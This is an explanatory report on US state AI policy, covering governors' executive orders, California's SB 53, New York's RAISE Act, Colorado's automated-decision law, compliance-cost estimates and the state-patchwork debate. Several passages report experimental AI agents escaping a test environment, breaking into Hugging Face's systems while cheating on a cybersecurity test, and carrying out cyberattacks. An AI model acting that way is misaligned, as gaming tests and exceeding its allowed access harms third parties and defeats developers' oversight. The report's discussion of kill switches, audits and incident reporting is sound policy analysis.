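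Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order on August 18 that removed all data centers from a state program that speeds up permits and set new requirements for those whose peak demand exceeds 25 megawatts, MeriTalk SLG (2026) reported. Denying a company faster review is easier to defend than refusing it a permit, because the company can still apply through the ordinary process. For a developer trying to open a data center before its competitors, though, a long delay may be almost as bad as a refusal.

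The market participant doctrine protects these data center conditions much less than it protects a purchasing term, because a state that grants or refuses a permit is regulating. The Supreme Court treated taxes the same way in *New Energy Company of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988). It rejected Ohio's attempt to defend a discriminatory fuel tax credit as market participation, calling the assessment of taxes "a primeval governmental activity". Louisiana may attach conditions to its exemption, but it would have to defend them under the ordinary rules for state regulation and taxation. Conditions about noise, water and power costs should be fairly safe because they concern the effects of the building itself. A governor who withheld a generator permit until a company changed how its chatbot answered questions would have a much harder case, and would first have to show that state permit law allowed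 it.

Companies can also build somewhere else. Virginia can ask for more than most states because it already has the world's best-known cluster of data centers, in Loudoun County. Pennsylvania also has bargaining power because more than 100 facilities have reportedly been proposed there. Louisiana had four data center campuses when Landry signed his order, and he was still trying to attract more. If Louisiana's conditions cost a developer more than the tax exemption is worth, the developer can turn down the exemption or build in another state.

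## How an executive order differs from a statute

A company can avoid a state's contract terms by not bidding, and the conditions on a tax break by paying the tax. It cannot avoid a statute so easily if it does business in the state. This is the main reason a legislature can do more about AI companies than a governor can, though a governor's order has some advantages.

| | Governor's order | Statute |
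|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take effect the day the governor signs it | Usually takes months to pass, and often months more to take effect |
| Who must obey | The agencies the governor directs | Anyone the legislature has power to regulate, including companies |
| Penalties | Discipline inside government, or loss of a state contract | Fines and other penalties that the legislature chooses |
| Money | Only what the legislature has already appropriated | The legislature can raise and appropriate more |
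| Public input | As much as the governor wants | Hearings, amendments and recorded votes |
| Court review | Courts mainly ask whether the governor had power to issue it | Courts can enforce it against companies or strike it down |
| Durability | The next governor can revoke it alone | Lasts until lawmakers change it, a court strikes it down or federal law displaces it |

An executive order's clearest advantage over a statute is speed. Governor Youngkin's ban on DeepSeek in Virginia took effect almost at once. By contrast, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some of that time went into improving the law. Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate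 specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

A state purchasing order can lead agencies to bind the state's own vendors, but reaching other companies takes a regulation. Accounts of executive orders often overstate who must obey them. In *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, the law firm Baker Botts says that California's March 2026 purchasing order is not enforceable in itself but will lead agencies to "bind companies operating GenAI within the state", which is true only of the state's vendors. For hiring, California already has Civil Rights Department regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

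A statute can create a project without securing enough money for it. Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI safety law, set up a group to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. More than a year after Governor Newsom signed the bill, a state report was still proposing ways to fund the cluster, including a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

Lawmakers also have to hear from more people than a governor does. One Assembly committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, and the bill's sponsors later changed it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). A governor can ask for public input but does not have to. In *Executive Order N-6-26* (Governor of California, 2026), on AI and jobs, Newsom told agencies to use what residents said on Engaged California, the state's online platform for public deliberation.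 The order requires this only "to the extent practicable", so an agency can consider residents' views without following them.

### Who can enforce an order

Governor Reeves's 2025 order on Mississippi's AI inventory ends with a clause under which private parties gain no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that they could enforce in court, according to the text in AGORA. Newsom's orders of May and September 2026 contain nearly the same words.

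Suppose a Mississippi agency uses software to screen benefits applications and leaves it out of the inventory. A rejected applicant cannot enforce the order in court to get the software added. Governor Reeves can press the agency to correct its form, and he can replace the agency's head if state law lets him. The state's technology department can also send the form back, as it in effect did when it followed up with late agencies in 2025. The legislature can question the agency or write the inventory into law, but neither it, the governor, nor the department has to act on the applicant's behalf.

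The clause leaves in place any rights that come from other sources. The applicant could still appeal the decision under the benefits program's rules, or sue for discrimination if the facts supported it. Someone harmed by an order can also argue that the governor had no power to issue it, as New York's state employees did successfully in the 1970s.

Statutes can rule out private lawsuits too. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so a resident who thinks an AI developer has broken that law must persuade the attorney general to sue. But the attorney general, an elected official, can take a private company to court, while a governor who enforces an order is mostly disciplining his or her own staff.

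### Two statutes that bind AI developers

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier model developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but differs on penalties, incident response and oversight.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
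|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| "Large" developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty of large developers | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | The same, and register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours |
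| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The most important duty is to follow the framework. According to a later California Assembly analysis, a large developer must describe how it approaches specified high-risk situations and then comply with what it wrote. The developer still chooses most of its own safety measures, so a vague framework commits it to less. But a company that publishes a specific promise and breaks it can face a fine, which no governor's order could impose.

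The final RAISE Act has two tiers, as Davis Polk (2026) explains. Every developer of a frontier model must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, while only large developers must register and publish a framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the act as limited to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but that threshold applies only to the second set of duties. The difference may be small in practice, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model without a great deal of revenue, though a well-funded startup could be an exception.

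New York's definition of a "catastrophic risk" includes a model that could materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that escapes a test and hacks another company might fall outside that part of the definition if nobody is hurt. California's definition has a similar weakness, and Newsom's September order asked for changes that would cover the hacking incidents of 2026.

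The two laws also keep much of the information from the public. New York requires companies to report incidents to the state but exempts those reports from its public records law, much as Reeves's order protects Mississippi's inventory forms from disclosure.

New York has been hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. The Department of Financial Services can write and enforce regulations under the act, and its new AI office opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, so it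 will have had little time to prepare before the first incident reports arrive.

When she announced that hire, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Newsom was asking for the same thing in California that week, but the legislature there would have to approve it. New York's legislature has already given an agency broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so Hochul may be able to require a kill switch by regulation. It is uncertain whether that power covers a kill switch, and a developer would probably challenge the rule.

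California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. It is unclear how much the suit relies on SB 53, if at all. But Bonta needed an existing law to sue, and none of Governor Newsom's executive orders on AI would have been enough.

### What happens when a new governor takes office

Reeves's order remains in force "until amended, superseded or rescinded". An order with this wording does not expire when the governor who issued it leaves office. But a governor can revoke it with only a signature, as a president can revoke a presidential order.

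Virginia and New Jersey both had AI orders when they changed governors in January 2026. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, replaced Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, in Virginia, and Mikie Sherrill replaced Phil Murphy, a fellow Democrat, in New Jersey. It is unclear whether either new governor has formally kept or rescinded her predecessor's AI orders. Spanberger issued her own AI order in September 2026, but it covers different subjects and does not clarify the status of the earlier Virginia orders.

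Judging by their content, Youngkin's ban on DeepSeek was more likely to last than his order on regulations. The ban takes almost no effort to keep, and a governor who lifted it would have to explain why. The requirement in the second order to use AI in periodic reviews took effect only about two weeks before he left office, so nearly all of that work depends on Spanberger's administration. An agency could neglect the reviews without anyone revoking the order.

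The cuts that Virginia's agencies had already made to regulations are much harder to reverse than the order, because an agency would generally have to go through public notice and comment again to restore a repealed regulation. An order's results can therefore outlast the order if an agency has turned them into a regulation or a signed contract. Mississippi's AI policy has similar protection because the technology department issued it under its own statutory powers as well as Reeves's order.

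California will be another test because several deadlines in Newsom's 2026 orders fall after January 2027, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, takes office.

### How California used orders to prepare new laws

Newsom's order of May 21, 2026, dealt with the possibility that AI will cost people their jobs. It gave agencies a long list of studies to complete:

- By August 19, the labor agency and two other offices had to review research on how AI affects work, including early signs of job losses. The state's employment department had to launch a dashboard on AI's effects, using unemployment insurance data.
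- By October 15, the labor agency had to examine how unions and employers bargain over AI. Another agency had to suggest ways to encourage AI that serves the public, possibly including a mandatory program funded from AI companies' revenue.
- By November 17, the labor agency had to recommend changes to California's WARN Act, which makes employers give notice before large layoffs. It also had to review severance pay and other help for workers who lose their jobs.

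The dashboard needed no new law because the employment department already holds the data. Changing the WARN Act requires legislation, as would a mandatory charge on AI companies. Newsom also could not command the state's universities, so the order only "requested" that they review their training.

California's order requires the state's employment department to publish a summary of what businesses tell it about technology and hiring twice a year through 2027, but it does not require businesses to respond. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* overstates this by listing "biannual employer reporting" on AI's role in hiring among the order's requirements.

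According to *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026), the September order came after experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An Anthropic researcher had then resigned with a public warning, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development.

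In response, Newsom's order first sped up work on two statutes he had just signed. The Government Operations Agency must post its criteria for independent verification organizations, the outside bodies that will review AI models, by May 1, 2027. It must complete the first steps toward a state registry of AI auditors by December 1, 2027. These commands took effect at once because the legislature had already assigned the work to the agency. Becerra could move the dates back as far as the statutes allow, but he couldn't cancel the duties without the legislature.

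Newsom also asked for advice on four possible changes to state law: resident auditors, a kill switch, outside checks on the safety documents that companies file, and reports on a wider range of incidents. The order does not require companies to do any of this (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

On September 23, Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)). The governor's office says that the Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted the group, along with the state's emergency services office. Some news accounts instead credit the group with writing the recommendations.

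Newsom released the 85-page report on November 18, two months after he ordered it, and it goes further than his four questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

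Other recommendations would amend SB 53 or fill gaps around it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story first published by the news site CalMatters, describes several:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
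- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- The state would license auditors, and it might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.

The last proposal addresses a weakness in private audits. Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. A company that chooses its own auditor can drop one that finds too many problems. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure, but the state would need officials who know enough to choose well.

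By early December, California's orders and report had produced the following:

| Measure | Status | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard on AI and jobs | Ordered in May | No new statute |
| Stronger layoff notices | The labor agency had to recommend changes by November 17 | A statute |
| Criteria for verification organizations | Due May 1, 2027, under the September order | No new statute |
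| Registry of AI auditors | First steps due December 1, 2027, under the September order | No new statute |
| Mandatory independent testing | In the November report | A statute |
| State power to shut down a model | In the November report | A statute |
| 48-hour incident reports | In the November report | An amendment to SB 53 |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | In the November report | A statute |

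On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He did not name them, but Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters story, describes related proposals from two senators. Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations. Josh Becker's would pace AI development, but he announced it on October 20, a month before the report came out, so it can't have originated with the report. Members cannot introduce bills until the new legislature meets on December 7.

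Newsom also said he would sign another order the following week, but it had not appeared by December 5. He said it would be "amplifying" the new bills and would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" so they could begin carrying out the laws soon after they passed. Before the bills passed, agencies could prepare by drafting standards, planning for staff and talking to possible auditors, but they could not enforce the bills or spend money that lawmakers had not appropriated. The order would also have only about a month under Newsom before Becerra could replace it.

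### Preparation or a substitute for lawmaking

Supporters of California's approach can point to SB 53. In 2024 Newsom convened experts on frontier AI, who published their report in June 2025, and the legislature passed SB 53 within months. The September 2026 order sped up the same process by giving legislators a detailed plan before their session began, while the hacking incidents were still recent. Andrew Freedman called the report "a detailed roadmap" for independent oversight, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra called it a starting point and promised to work with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

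Newsom could have gotten a report without a formal order. Any governor can ask an agency for advice, and he convened the 2024 experts by asking them. The September order added the earlier dates for the two statutes and a public deadline that would have embarrassed him if the agency had missed it.

One argument against governing by order is that a governor can appear to be acting on a problem after blocking a law about it, while companies go on as before. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch, then ordered a study of the same idea two years later. In October 2025 he also vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system, and seven months later he ordered a set of studies on AI and work.

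Newsom had some reason to change his mind about the kill switch, because the incidents of 2026 gave much better evidence that AI agents could escape their developers' control. The bill he vetoed might also have been a poor way to require one. Still, developers have gone two years without a duty he now supports, and his September order did not shorten that period.

Newsom could also have called California legislators into a special session, where bills can take effect sooner than in an ordinary one, but he did not. He raised the possibility in September. When the report came out, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged him to call a session or use his existing authority, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted him and the legislature to act immediately. By December 1, it looked more likely that if anyone called a session, it would be Becerra. Newsom could fairly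 answer that legislators had little to vote on until the report was finished, and that by then they had only weeks left in office.

When a reporter asked whether the planned December order was meant to influence Becerra, Newsom replied that he was leading his own administration. The order would probably influence Becerra anyway, because an incoming governor has to decide whether to stop programs that agencies have already started. That pressure is modest, and the legislature can still reject every bill.

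On the evidence so far, the September order looks more like preparation for legislation than a substitute for it. It called for specific amendments to state law, and lawmakers had drafts within weeks of the response. The May order is harder to defend this way because most of its studies were not tied to any bill. If lawmakers pass nothing on layoffs in 2027, its main products will be a dashboard and reports, and employers that replace staff with AI will have the same legal duties as before Newsom signed it.

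## Why separate state rules create a coordination problem

If California's legislature requires AI developers to submit to independent tests, their products may change for people in every state, though only Californians elected the legislators. This creates a coordination problem because each state weighs what an AI rule will do for its own residents, while some of the benefits and harms fall on people elsewhere. States may therefore pass rules that do the country more harm than good, and fail to pass others that would leave every state better off.

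### Two worked examples

In a hypothetical country of ten equal states, each state has a tenth of the customers, workers and shareholders. One state is considering requiring a disclosure form that no other state uses. The form is worth 2 units to the state's residents but costs companies 10, because they have to change a product they sell nationwide. Companies pass that cost on to people in all ten states, so the state's own residents bear only 1. The state adopts the rule because its residents gain 1 on net, but the country as a whole loses 8.

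Suppose one of ten states is considering a safety rule that would make AI systems harder to use for attacks on hospitals. Inspecting and testing the systems costs the state 4. The rule is worth 20 nationwide, but the state gets only a tenth of that, or 2. It decides against the rule, and the other nine states do so for the same reason. If all ten had adopted it, each would have spent 4 and received 20, 2 from each state's rule, for a net gain of 16.

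| | Special rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the state that adopts it | 2 | 2 |
| Cost to that state | 1 | 4 |
| What the state does | Adopts it | Declines |
| Net effect on the country if one state adopts it | −8 | +16 |
| Net effect on each state if all ten adopt their own | −8 | +16 |

Both examples assume that lawmakers care only about their own residents and that states cannot make a binding deal. The first also assumes that the form does not benefit people in other states, that companies comply instead of leaving, and that each state's form is different. If all ten states required the same form, companies might pay the 10 only once while residents gained 2 in each state, and the country would gain 10 overall. The harm therefore depends on how much the rules differ, which a count of state laws does not measure.

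The safety example assumes that the adopting state bears the whole cost and that each additional state's rule adds the same amount of protection. It also assumes that no state is large enough to receive more than a fifth of the national benefit, because such a state would adopt the rule alone.

California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for frontier developers, although each has less than an eighth of the country's people. The example is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast. One likely reason is that these states had little to lose by passing the laws. The major developers mostly supported California's SB 53 or stayed neutral, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Lawmakers may also care about people outside their state, or expect voters to reward them for acting. Still, 47 states have not passed such a law, roughly as one would expect from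 the example.

### How many AI laws states have passed

White House AI czar David Sacks described the states as going "in fifty different directions" and cited about 1,200 AI bills. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, replied that such claims do not match what states have enacted. The institute's argument is stronger, because bills that fail in committee impose no duties.

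MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 1,136 AI bills and 136 new laws as of November 21, 2025. Most of the laws ask nothing of the companies that develop or deploy AI:

| What the 136 laws do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video | 65 |
| Impose duties only on public bodies | 19 |
| Impose no duties, for example by creating a study group | 26 |
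| Put narrow duties on private developers or deployers | 21 |
| Put broad duties on private developers or deployers | 5 |

Even the five broad laws vary in significance. Three are from California: SB 53, a law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, and a law on hidden labels in AI-generated content. Texas banned certain uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Utah only extended an existing law on telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. These laws cover different subjects, so a company could probably obey all five with a single version of its product.

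MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that the totals had risen to 1,208 bills and 144 laws by the end of the year, and that 28 of the laws imposed duties on private companies.

Other trackers report very different numbers. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reports 22 by June 27, based on data from the Brookings Institution. The four days between those dates cannot explain a gap of 99 laws, so the difference must come mainly from what each tracker counts as an AI law.

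MultiState uses a broad definition that includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items. *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), focuses on rules companies would have to follow. It leaves out criminal law updates, election rules and bills that mention AI only in passing, and counts 210 bills. Governors had signed eleven of these and were still considering nine. Totals also depend on how trackers count matching bills. New York often introduces two to pass one law, and MultiState counts both as bills but only one as a law.

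The narrower counts are better for judging the burden on companies than broader ones, such as the figure of 1,200 bills. The broader counts are more useful for judging how interested legislators are.

Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws passed in 29 states by July 1, 2026, down from 39 states at the same point in 2025. Fourteen of the new laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Most of the fourteen build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, so a company has far fewer than fourteen different rules to learn. The laws still differ on some points, since bills with Republican support more often require strong age checks.

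Rules on automated decisions are a better example of a real patchwork. California and Colorado both have new rules taking effect on January 1, 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that they have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules apply only to businesses that its consumer privacy law already covers, so they won't cover some automated systems that Colorado regulates. A lender that operates in both states has to work out separately whether each state's rules apply to it.

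### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's rules are what is left of a much more ambitious law. On May 17, 2024, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on AI systems that make or shape important decisions about people. The House passed it by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Each violation could cost a company up to $20,000, according to a fiscal note by the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

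*Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reported that Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked for changes before it took effect in February 2026. Less than a month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez promised in a letter to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024). They called a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" a significant challenge for the technology sector and said they hoped for a national framework. But most of their letter is about Colorado's own companies, which had warned of high costs, lost jobs and trouble raising capital. That fits the first worked example, in which a state responds mainly to the share of the cost that falls within its borders.

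Revising the act took two years. Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session or in a special session that August, so they only postponed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). The act was the only state law named in that December's presidential order on state AI laws. A task force convened by Polis then spent six months on a new framework, and the 2026 bill adopted many of its recommendations, according to the Colorado House Democrats.

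After that, the legislature moved quickly. Senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14, after votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records. The new law replaces the old one completely:

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Companies had a duty to prevent it | No such duty, though existing discrimination law still applies |
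| Paperwork | Risk management policies and yearly impact assessments | Technical documentation from developers, and records kept for three years |
| Notice | Tell people when AI is involved in an important decision, and explain a decision that goes against them | Much the same, with the explanation due within 30 days |
| Challenging a decision | Correct the data or appeal for human review | Correct the data or ask for human review |
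| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must allow 60 days to fix a curable violation until 2030 |

The most important loss for consumers is the duty to prevent discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) singles out. Under the new law, a rejected tenant can learn that software played a part in the decision and ask a person to review it, but the landlord does not have to check beforehand whether the software is biased.

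The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Weiser's department was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two allied organizations asked for stronger rules.

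Supporters of a national standard can fairly cite this history. For two years, companies had to prepare for a law whose content and starting date kept changing. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025) described employers as stuck in "compliance limbo". Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, blames the act for helping to start a "tech-exodus", citing a report by the Chamber's own foundation. The claim could be true, since companies can change their plans before a law takes effect, but testing it would require comparing Colorado with similar states that had no such law.

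MultiState draws the opposite lesson, that states can "discover and correct policy mistakes effectively". Colorado fixed its law before anyone had to obey it, and its trouble was one reason no other state passed a similar law in 2025. Dawson and colleagues note that bills modeled on Colorado's died in committee in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland. Virginia's bill came closest, but Governor Youngkin vetoed it. New York's Senate did pass a Colorado-style bill in 2026, however, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

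Colorado corrected its course, as MultiState says, but calling this an "experiment" overstates what the state learned. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination or what companies would have paid to comply. Other states learned that the act was hard to draft and unpopular with business.

### What the rules cost companies

The most quoted estimate of the 2024 act's cost comes from the Common Sense Institute (2025), which projected that Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), the full version of the study, describes the institute as a "leading voice for free enterprise" founded by business and community leaders.

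The study assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, health care and housing, and put that figure into a standard model of the regional economy. It did not measure the act's cost to companies. It gives three reasons for choosing 1 percent: caution, a lack of data, and a wish to show that even a small cost could do great damage. The estimated loss of 40,000 jobs therefore depends on that assumption. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, the loss would presumably be much smaller. The study also leaves out most effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

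For AI developers, the study based its estimates on research into Europe's 2018 data protection law, after which venture capital deals fell. Applying the smallest reported fall to Colorado's venture capital gave an estimate of 328 fewer jobs in 2030. Applying the largest to the growth of the state's whole technology sector gave 30,359. The Colorado Sun reported the higher estimate, as 30,000 jobs at risk.

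Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, extended this work to the whole country. They estimated that rules like Colorado's could lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. They also gave a much higher estimate, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP, based on a 1 percent decline in productivity that they said the Common Sense Institute "projects". But the institute had described the 1 percent decline as an assumption in its Colorado analysis. It had taken the figure from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that used it to calculate a $38 billion loss for Florida.

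Crenshaw and Richards make a more basic mistake by presenting their figures as the cost of the patchwork, when they modeled one set of rules applied in every state. Congress would impose the same cost if it passed Colorado's 2024 act as a national law. Measuring the cost of the patchwork itself would require comparing fifty different rules with a single rule of the same strictness, and none of these studies does that.

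California's estimate has a sounder method. The state commissioned economists to assess its draft privacy rules, and Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains how they did it. For the part on automated decisions:

1. They estimated that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes.
2. At $91.14 an hour, that came to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year.
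3. They counted 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law and averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of them had to comply.
4. The result was about $835 million in the first year, followed by $125 million to $250 million a year.

The first step is the weak point because the economists relied on their own judgment to estimate the hours. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, thinks the total is too low. He argues that the state should have assumed all the businesses would comply, and that outside contractors charge far more than the official wage. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and their answers ranged from 80 to 730, which is a reason to distrust all such estimates, including the chatbots'.

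Using the state's numbers, Rinehart estimates the ten-year cost of the automated decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. This appears to be ten times too high. A first-year cost of $835 million, followed by nine years at $125 million to $250 million a year, comes to roughly $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion at the 2 percent discount rate he uses.

The number of affected businesses also matters. Crenshaw and Richards warn that California's privacy, cybersecurity and AI rules together will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. They extend this warning to 29.2 million small businesses in other states, using a local coffee shop as their example. But California's economists counted about 52,000 covered businesses in total, so very few coffee shops will ever have to comply. The Chamber's claim that 65 percent of small businesses worry about conflicting state rules is better supported, but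 that worry is weak evidence of what the rules will cost.

No comparable estimate exists for the law that Colorado will enforce. In October 2026 Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost, and asked for one. The request is reasonable, because the older figures describe a law that Colorado has repealed, and new figures would improve the arguments on both sides.

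### The case for one national standard

The case for uniform rules is strongest when they apply to an AI model itself. A developer normally offers the same model in every state, and building and testing a separate version for one state could be expensive. The developer can leave a small state to avoid its rules, but it can hardly give up California or New York, so it tends to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards write that nationwide businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". For example, a developer in Utah may have to change its product for customers in Ohio because of a California law.

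The complaint that one state sets the rule for the whole country is different from the complaint about a patchwork, because if every company followed California's rule, the country would have a single rule. When state rules differ in degree, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every safety incident by the shortest state deadline will meet all the deadlines. This doesn't work when states define an incident differently, ask for different forms, or impose opposite requirements. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* warned in 2024 of "confusing parochial policies" of this kind. As with purchasing terms, the burden is heaviest for small companies.

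A national standard could also solve the problem in the safety example, because Congress represents everyone who would share the benefit of 20. Supporters of uniformity mention this less often, perhaps because it is an argument for more regulation. A federal law that only stopped states from acting would prevent the loss of 8 from the special rule, but it would leave the country without the safety rule and stop a state like California from passing one anyway. MultiState thinks one national standard would "of course" be preferable to differing state laws, but points out that no federal framework exists to replace them.

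### The case for state experiments

Trying several AI rules has some value because nobody yet knows which ones work, and the worked examples leave this out. Suppose the special rule causes the country a loss of 8. If the other nine states were about to adopt similar rules but decide against it after seeing the result, they avoid nine more losses of the same size. A bad federal law would affect everyone at once, and Congress might take years to amend it.

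Rules that look promising can spread, as California's SB 53 did to New York and Illinois. States also have different needs. The Council of State Governments recommends leaving the choice of rules to each state's lawmakers and residents because an AI initiative that succeeds in one state may fail in another, according to Government Technology's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025).

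A large state with strict rules can even help the others. If California's safety rules lead a developer to make its model safer for everyone, people in the other 49 states are protected without their states passing a law. In the worked examples, that would reduce the national loss from the special rule and might provide some of the missing safety.

But the tendency to follow the strictest state weakens the case for letting states experiment. When developers apply California's rule everywhere, Texas no longer has a different policy in practice, and researchers cannot compare the two states to see whether the rule did any good. States can learn much more from rules on how people use AI, because companies can comply differently in each state. Illinois, for instance, bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions. Researchers could compare its patients with those in a neighboring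 state that allows it.

The benefits and burdens of such rules also fall mostly within the state that makes them. When New Mexico tells its nursing board to set standards for AI, this mainly affects nurses and patients in New Mexico. Of the 26 laws in MultiState's November count that bind private companies, 15 put narrow duties on deployers, in fields such as health care, schools and food delivery. So a large part of the existing patchwork of state rules is in areas where the coordination problem is weakest. A sensible division would leave most rules about uses to the states and rules about models to Congress, provided that Congress enacted them. Large insurers and employers would still have to follow several sets of rules, as they already do in other areas of state law.

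### What governors' orders add

Governors' orders add little to the burden on companies in general, but this is hard to see in some counts of state actions. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* finds 271 major state actions on AI over the years, a total that combines executive orders with statutes and regulations. Such a count gives an order to list the chatbots that state employees use the same weight as SB 53.

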